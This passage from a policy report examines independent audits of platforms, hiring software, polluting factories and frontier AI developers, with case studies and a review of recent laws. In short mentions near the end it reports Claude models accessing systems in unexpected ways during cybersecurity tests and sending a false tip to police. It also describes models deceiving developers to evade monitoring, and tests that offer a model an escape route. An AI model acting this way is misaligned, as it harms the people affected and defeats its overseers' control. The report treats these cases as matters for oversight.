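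Meta's problems with reporting tools and appeals are more troubling for the auditors. None of the five findings in Meta's first audit concerned the reporting tools or the appeals process, so the auditor had either judged them compliant or reached no conclusion. Either way, the audit did not warn the public. The European Commission later raised concerns, and Meta agreed to make changes. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the company has four months to carry them out.

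An attentive auditor might also have noticed the problem with scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Anyone could have seen this by comparing the assessments, without the Commission's investigative powers. An auditor could then have asked Meta which measures had failed and why it had not replaced them. The Commission's list of evidence includes complaints passed on by Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators and Meta's answers to the Commission's questions, but it doesn't specifically mention the audits.

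TikTok's case is similar. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission alleges that the feed can draw vulnerable people into repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the Commission acknowledged TikTok had identified some of these problems itself, but said the company had failed to analyze them properly or adopt suitable safeguards. Checking only whether TikTok had a risk assessment that covered the right harms might not have revealed these failures.

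This comparison can't show how often auditors are wrong in general, because the Commission investigates only some services and duties, and probably chooses those where it expects to find a breach. In a fairer test, the Commission would examine a random sample of auditors' positive conclusions in detail and publish how many it agreed with.

### Whether the audits have reduced harm

The European reports are public, so readers can see which services published an audit, what the auditor found on each duty, and whether the company accepted the recommendations. They can also compare findings on the same duty from year to year. Journalists at Tech Policy Press have put the reports in a searchable library that people can query with an AI assistant. This makes comparisons easier, although errors in the extracted text can hide relevant passages.

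None of this shows whether users are safer, as Scott and Jahangir point out. For example, Articles 27 and 38 require a platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. KPMG found no negative conclusions on these duties in 2025. But a platform can comply with both while its standard feed keeps showing a depressed teenager videos about hopelessness.

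The duty to reduce systemic risks relates more directly to harm to users, but KPMG found that companies often failed to link their safeguards to measurable controls. For a platform's feed, a suitable measure would be the number of minors who watched more than 20 videos about self-harm in a day, before and after the company changed its recommendations. Even a large fall might have another cause, such as the end of a news event that had increased interest in the subject. The company could isolate the effect of the change by introducing it first for randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest.

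The DSA also requires audits of every service above the size threshold, so there are no similar platforms without audits to compare with. Audits began alongside other new duties and Commission investigations. If a platform became safer after 2023, it would be difficult to determine how much the audits contributed.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor groups people by sex, race and ethnicity, calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

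This method produces a precise figure that readers can compare across tools, which the European audits rarely provide. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't show whether the selected applicants were the best qualified, or whether the tool discriminates by age or disability.

A bigger problem is that few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Many may not have used such a tool, and the law applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that decides it doesn't can publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell it apart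 from one that is ignoring the law.

The New York State Comptroller later criticized the city's enforcement, which relied heavily on complaints. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, so they are poorly placed to complain. The EU avoids this problem by publishing a list of the services that need an audit, so everyone can see when a report is missing. New York could require every large employer to declare whether it uses automated hiring tools, including tools it considers exempt, and check a random sample of the answers.

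## What experiments and past failures show about auditors' incentives

In Europe and California, a company usually chooses and pays its auditor. X hired a different auditor after FTI's critical report. Whatever X's reason, other audit firms could conclude that being strict would lose them clients. Most of the evidence on whether this incentive distorts reports comes from outside AI, and the best comes from a randomized experiment with polluting factories in India.

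### When leniency pays

Suppose Pellow's auditor must decide whether to report that nobody reads alerts at night. The auditor expects $1 million in profit from future work for Pellow, and a negative report would raise the chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points. If the auditor hides the problem, there is a 2 percent chance that somebody finds out, which would cost the auditor $10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients.

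Expected cost of an honest report = 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

Expected cost of a false report = 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000

The auditor does better financially by hiding the problem unless the chance of getting caught is above 5 percent. Many auditors would report it anyway, and few would lie outright. But an auditor under this pressure might run fewer tests or accept a weak explanation, perhaps without noticing their own bias.

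A small firm with only $1 million to lose would have to face a 50 percent chance of getting caught before honesty became the more profitable choice. Inspections are rarely that thorough, so it may be more practical to reduce how much money an auditor loses by being honest. If a regulator assigned the auditor to Pellow for a fixed term and a fixed fee, the auditor would not risk losing that work by writing a negative report.

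### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of many heavily polluting factories since 1996. The factory hires an auditor, who measures its pollution in three seasons and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

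Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system worked badly. Regulators, auditors and factories all told them that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

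Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" typically came about ten days after the audit.
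- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
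|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles that back-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors also missed some very clean factories, probably because it was cheaper to write down a number just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it) than to measure. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

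Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the new rules. A comparison that also accounts for actual pollution shows a difference in the same direction, but with less certainty. These results suggest that the old system's main problem was incentives rather than a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

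### Why pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules also affected the average, and capping the highest readings reduced the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. However, the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

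The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in less than 10 percent of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful audits therefore gave very dirty factories a strong reason to clean up, but gave slightly dirty ones little reason to. New York City's bias audits create no such incentive because they set no minimum result.

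Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. When bonuses began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported rose sharply, which suggests the bonuses helped. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else could have caused the rise.

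gulzar05 (2015), a blogger, objects that the old system was so bad that almost any reform would have looked good, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. The size of the improvement may indeed be specific to Gujarat. A financial auditor with a valuable reputation has more to lose than a firm that sells reports for a few hundred dollars. But the objection doesn't make the result less relevant to AI, where companies still choose their own auditors.

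According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The experiment lasted only two years, so it can't show whether the benefits persist. For example, the people who double-check the work might eventually start colluding with auditors.

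### Back-checks without a single measurement

The hardest part of the experiment to copy in AI is the back-check, in which a second engineer repeats the reading ten days later with the same instrument in the same chimney. No instrument measures how safe a chatbot is, and Pellow may have changed the chatbot between the two visits.

Inspectors can still recheck many of the facts behind a conclusion. If Pellow's auditor reports that staff answered 290 of 300 alerts on time, an inspector can reread the files for 60 of those alerts. The inspector can also recalculate the filter's recall or rerun test conversations if Pellow has kept the logs and the exact version of the model.

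Duflo and colleagues mention another option from economic theory, in which whoever commissions the work secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The experiments with planted flaws in AI models are similar. An oversight body could give auditors a test model with a hidden defect, or add invented late responses to a copy of Pellow's case files. Auditors who missed these planted problems could lose their accreditation. This would test an auditor's skill and effort, but an auditor who recognized the exercise might work harder than on a real audit. It also wouldn't show whether the auditor would report a real problem against a client's wishes.

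The AI market is also much smaller. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar factories, so the researchers could assign auditors at random and rank them by accuracy. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ greatly, so a low score might only mean that an auditor had a difficult client.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about who could access their data. The settlement required a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" to review the company's privacy program every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald.

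PwC's report for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, was improperly collecting Facebook users' data during part of that period. According to the American privacy group EPIC, the collection took place in 2014–2016 (*FOIA Cases*) and affected 87 million people (EPIC, 2018).

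One failure was in the scope of the privacy reviews that the FTC ordered. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) shows that Facebook's management wrote the criteria for its reviews, which relied heavily on management's statements. Google's reviews under a similar order had the same weakness. They checked seven general points, such as whether Google had a written privacy program and employees working on it. Neither company's review appears to have traced where users' data went, which might have exposed the problem with outside apps. Gray had only redacted copies, so the full reports may contain more. The FTC was partly responsible, because its orders did not clearly define what a review had to include.

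Facebook's assessor also lacked access to information it needed. Facebook gave users' data to the developers of outside apps without vetting them first, and relied on punishing those who broke its rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that the punishment depended partly on how much money the developer brought in, and that Facebook never told its assessor. The assessor could have checked for this without being told, by comparing how quickly and severely Facebook had punished a random sample of violations.

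MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* describes one early warning from PwC, a caveat in its first report on Facebook, from 2013. Facebook required phone makers to go through a certification process before accessing its data, but gave PwC little evidence that it had checked the phone makers' statements. PwC still approved the controls overall. The FTC received the report, so a more attentive regulator could have followed up.

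It is harder to show that PwC's incentives affected its conclusions. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported that PwC could not complete its next report, from June 2019, but wrote that it would otherwise have found the controls ineffective, the opposite of its earlier conclusion. By then the FTC was investigating Facebook, so a false approval was much riskier for PwC. That fits the incentive model, but PwC also had far more evidence of Facebook's failings than it did in 2017. Incompetence is a less likely explanation for the earlier approval, since the same firm found serious problems once it looked more critically.

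In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter reviews. According to an FTC fact sheet, only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor. The assessor must do its own sampling and testing and may not rely mainly on management's statements. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports on the first review under these rules, by the consulting firm Protiviti in 2021. Protiviti found gaps even though Facebook had made extensive improvements by then, while PwC had approved a weaker program three times. The stricter rules may explain the difference, but so may the change of assessor or the scandal itself.

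### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this arrangement affects ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang studied how one agency rated collateralized debt obligations, complex investments built from bundles of debt that lost heavily in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than its business team did. The more the two teams disagreed about an investment, the more likely the agency was to downgrade it later.

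Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake with a company.

Incentives appear to be the main problem, because the agency in the first study already employed people who could make better judgments. The second study suggests that having the users of a report pay for it would help. For AI audits, the payers could be insurers or large business customers, though they may have their own biases. An insurer cares about the losses it covers, which might not include a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

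### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American startup, sold software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and certificates under ISO 27001, an information security standard. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused it of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver alleges in *Delve* (2026) that the audit firms were "certification mills" that approved the reports without doing the work. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* that Delve disputes the claims and says the reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates.

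According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were almost identical, including their grammatical errors. Templates could explain much of this. Cyber Matters also alleges that conclusions were written before a client had described its company, which templates would not explain.

All 259 of the type 2 reports stated that the company had no security incidents during the period covered. Cyber Matters considers this close to impossible, but the likelihood depends on how common incidents are. If each company had a 5 percent chance of an incident that belonged in the report, the chance of none in 259 would be about 1 in 590,000. At 1 percent, which is conceivable for small startups over a few months, it would be about 7 percent. The absence of reported incidents is a good reason to check the underlying records, but it doesn't prove fraud.

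If the allegations are true, the main failure was in the incentives. Customers wanted a certificate quickly, and Delve wanted to provide one. The audit firms presumably depended on Delve for work, so a strict firm would have risked losing many clients at once. Limits on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client would not prevent this if each startup counted as a separate client, even though Delve had referred them all.

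IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certificates. That risk gives customers a reason to check an auditor's work, but a hospital or school buying a chatbot usually lacks the access and expertise to do so.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

The Gujarat experiment provides good evidence for assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, at least when combined with back-checks. For AI, purely random assignment could produce a poor match, such as an accounting firm with no AI specialists or an evaluator that already works for the company. A regulator could instead draw from a short list of qualified auditors without conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex industries, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works.

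Companies would pay a levy into the fund, and somebody would have to set the auditors' fees. Fees that are too low encourage auditors to skip work, as in Gujarat before the reform, while fees that are too high waste money. A flat fee also gives auditors no financial reason to investigate further when they find something suspicious, so the fund should be able to pay for extra work.

The 2019 Facebook order is a less drastic alternative. The company still hires its assessor but needs the regulator's approval to appoint or remove one. Under such a rule, X would have needed the European Commission's permission to drop FTI. The rule protects an auditor from dismissal after a critical report, but an auditor who hopes for work from other companies still has a reason to be lenient.

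### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation limits how many years an auditor can work for the same client, which reduces the future income at stake. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, because each factory still chose its next auditor and could pick another lenient one. In the United States, three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favor of mandatory rotation, but Congress did not include it in its 2002 audit reform. Rotation also forces companies to explain their systems to a new auditor every few years, which is expensive for complex AI models. Rotation makes more sense if someone other than the company chooses the next auditor.

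A cooling-off period stops people from moving directly between an auditor and the companies it examines. The prospect of a well-paid job at an AI developer can influence an auditor just as future fees can. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply in both directions. This reduces the supply of auditors, because many people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them. None of the cases above tests whether cooling-off periods work. A reasonable compromise would be to bar people from auditing their recent employer but let them audit its competitors, if they no longer hold shares in the former employer.

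### Inspecting the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002 as a nonprofit that decides who may perform these audits and investigates and fines auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could revoke accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

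The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the power to punish auditors achieves little unless somebody regularly checks their work. Under the old rules, the regulator could ban dishonest auditors but rarely reviewed their reports. Tentative evidence also suggests that checks help by themselves. When an audit firm had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old rules, its other reports on factories under those rules became more accurate, even though the back-checks did not affect its pay. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

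The extra cost of inspecting audits could be modest. If an inspector repeated a quarter of the work on one audit in five, total spending on audits would rise by about 5 percent, plus the cost of running the inspecting body. Recruiting inspectors may be harder than funding them, since they would need the same scarce skills as the auditors. California plans to register AI auditors, but a register without inspections would resemble Gujarat's old certification system.

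### Liability

Making auditors pay for the harm caused by careless or false reports raises the cost of getting caught. In Pellow's case, doubling that cost from $10 million to $20 million would lower the chance of detection needed to make honesty worthwhile from 5 to 2.5 percent. But a small firm can go bankrupt, so liability deters it only if it has insurance or enough money of its own. An insurer might also inspect the firm's methods before offering cover.

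Too much liability can make audits less useful. Auditors of online platforms in Europe have withheld conclusions on the most contested duties, perhaps partly because they feared legal trouble. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Such protection is sensible if a court can examine the auditor's working papers. Otherwise, an auditor could claim it by pointing to a checklist, even if nobody had done the tests listed.

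## Laws and agreements that require audits of frontier AI developers

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first U.S. state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California then passed two laws about AI auditors, and six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These laws and promises, along with a European code of practice, differ widely in how much they require.

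| Rule | Outside examination | Who picks the examiner | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audit of large frontier developers | The developer | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Requires no audit, but auditors must register | The company, from a public register | Register by January 1, 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Requires no audit; the state will designate expert auditors | The company, if it wants one | Criteria by January 1, 2028 |
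| White House accord | Voluntary promise to hire an auditor | The developer | December 31, 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Outside tests of the most powerful models, for companies that sign | The developer | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

### Whom the Illinois law covers

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Every company that trains such a model must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each release. Only large frontier developers need an audit, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. A company with $400 million in revenue would not need one, even if its model were just as dangerous as a larger developer's.

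The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harms that occur in separate incidents don't count, whatever their total, so an auditor under this law has no reason to examine how a chatbot treats suicidal teenagers.

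LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0.

### What the auditor examines

Under the Illinois law, from January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, it must hire an independent auditor every year. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The first auditors will have little history of compliance with the law to examine, although they could look at how the company followed the similar framework that California already requires.

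The Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework, public reports on new models, summaries of internal risks for the state, and truthful statements about safety. Separate sections cover incident reports and whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. The framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents, and the developer must follow it, so an auditor can examine that response. It is less clear that the auditor must check whether the developer reported incidents to the state on time. A developer could remove the doubt by including incident reports in the auditor's contract.

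The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the law doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve, explicitly ban the auditor from selling the client other services, or give the state a role in choosing the auditor. Professional standards may fill some of these gaps, but they would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor, as X did with FTI after FTI's critical report.

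Under SB 315, the developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can forbid copying and require the auditor to come to its premises to read the materials. Like California's chatbot law, SB 315 does not mention staff interviews or tests of the model by the auditor.

### What "substantially complied" would tell a reader

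The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, a phrase the law does not define. It must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

An auditor who merely counted steps could find substantial compliance if a developer completed 19 of the 20 steps its framework lists for a release, even if the skipped step was the test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few readers would object to the same finding if the developer had only forgotten to file the minutes of a meeting. Readers should therefore look at the list of deviations before the overall finding.

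A favorable report would be good evidence that the company has a framework on the required subjects and mostly follows it. It would not show that the framework is strict enough, because the law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject and sets no maximum level of risk. A developer that promises to delay any model that gives novices significant help with a biological weapon could receive the same finding as one that promises only to discuss such a result at a senior meeting. Homewood and colleagues would leave the question of strictness to a separate adequacy review, which Illinois does not require.

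The law also doesn't specify a level of assurance, whether reasonable, limited, or one of the AALs proposed for frontier developers. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so an expert could judge how thorough the audit was, but other readers would benefit from a stated level.

### Publication, incidents and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The public sees less of California's child safety audits, for which the company publishes only its own summary.

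State officials have no clear right to the full text either, because the developer can redact the copy they request. If a developer blacked out an embarrassing finding and cited security, officials might have no easy way to tell.

From 2027, large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then compare this list with the published audits to see if any are missing, which is impossible under New York City's law on hiring software. A developer that never files won't appear on the list, but there are so few companies of this size that journalists would probably notice.

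Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for its incident reports, according to Levi and colleagues.

The definition of an incident is narrow, however. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report a theft under that heading if the thief had copied the weights but not yet used them. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have counted either. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that counts even without an injury, provided it happens outside a test designed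 to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Attorney General must sue to impose the main penalties, which are limited to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can also impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or a false one is uncorrected. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01 percent of that revenue, while the maximum fine under Europe's Digital Services Act would be $600 million. Skipping the audit might still save little, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 work costs at most about $600,000.

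A developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, so the deviations listed in an audit report could be used against it. This gives the audit some force, but also gives the developer another reason to promise little in its framework.

### California's two lists of auditors

Illinois requires an audit but does little to define a good auditor. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that will create public lists of AI auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire any of them.

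AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law without joining it. Under the final text, which CalMatters reproduces, applicants need only supply contact details, any certifications, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that refers to the standards they use. Registered auditors must assign competent staff, but they don't have to pass an exam or prove a minimum amount of experience. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, which would help an inspector repeat the work.

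The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill "premature". At a hearing summarized by Citizen Portal, the Chamber's Laura Bennett argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a register without them would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". Rob Ellerveld, head of the Transparency Coalition, supported the bill and compared AI audits to audited financial statements. Bennett had a point, since being on the register will be weak evidence of an auditor's quality, but the register gives people a place to complain about bad auditors. Legislators later moved the register's start from 2027 to 2029, which leaves more time to develop standards.

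SB 813 should produce a more selective list. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their proposed metrics and methods, and the agency must consider their technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work, keep poor records or have cybersecurity lapses. This resembles accreditation, although the law doesn't require the state to recheck any audits.

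State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An audit could still help a company that is sued over harm from its AI system, because the court may treat an audit done under one of the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is a reasonable balance, because a careful company gets some credit and an injured person can still win.

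An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission, and its criteria apply to auditors rather than AI systems. Working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards. Auditors may therefore have a state designation in 2028 but no detailed state definition of a safe model.

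### The European code of practice

The European Union relies on outside evaluation more than on audits. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter must test these models themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test them. They may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already met the code's conditions, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

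The exception for a shortage of evaluators is practical, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to search hard for one. The underlying duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, a power that SB 315 does not give Illinois officials.

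### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on September 29, 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord has four layers: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the commitments as "morally binding" and mentions that federal legislation could follow.

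The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published the following deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
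- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive its first report in 2028, and still comply. The board committees that meet in January will probably have no audit to read, since even AAL-1 work takes at least a few weeks. Auditors also need criteria before they start, but companies have until a month after the hiring deadline to put their minimum standards in place. Because these standards are internal, an auditor who checked only whether a company met them could approve very weak controls.

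*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the planned controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Claude models accessed systems in unexpected ways in the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, so the controls address a real problem. An auditor could give a model an apparent way out of a closed test environment and check whether the company's monitoring detects an attempt to use it.

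Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if companies had to use accredited firms. Her objection is still a good one, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that designed its controls. The signatories could at least adopt Illinois's bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result.

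*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is largely fair, since none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its audit or give it to the government. But auditors could start work under the accord a year before Illinois requires audits.

### Proposals in Congress

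Congress has not passed an audit requirement for frontier developers. A discussion draft from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a part on transparency, "independent verification" and whistleblowers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three later proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft in early December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

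None of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers could end up with two sets of examiners. Illinois lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but that rule must require independent third-party audits. If Congress chose government evaluators instead, developers would still need the Illinois audit. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify as equivalent either, because Illinois law also calls for the federal rule to cover incident reporting.

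### Private auditors or public inspectors

Many supporters of private audits see them as an addition to government oversight. Brundage and colleagues want an official body to inspect the auditors. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, quoted by the Daily Herald, said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". The practical argument for private auditors is that few people understand frontier models, and audit firms can pay them more than most public agencies can. AI developers also pay for the audits, which saves public money.

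The main argument for government inspection is that inspectors do not rely on the companies they inspect for business. They can also use legal powers to obtain evidence, compare it with classified information about threats, and impose penalties. The Gujarat experiment supports part of this argument, because auditors reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them. But private auditors still took the measurements, so the experiment does not show that public employees would have done the job better.

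Government inspections can also be weak or secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Companies can decline to take part, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Three months later, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The public learns less from a confidential government review than from a redacted private audit. A government may also be lenient with a company it buys from or considers vital to competition with China.

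Combining private and public auditing would avoid some of these problems. Private auditors could do the long yearly examination, and a small public inspectorate could receive their full reports, repeat a random sample of their work and handle classified evidence. Illinois has only the private auditors.

### Capture, cost and conflicting rules

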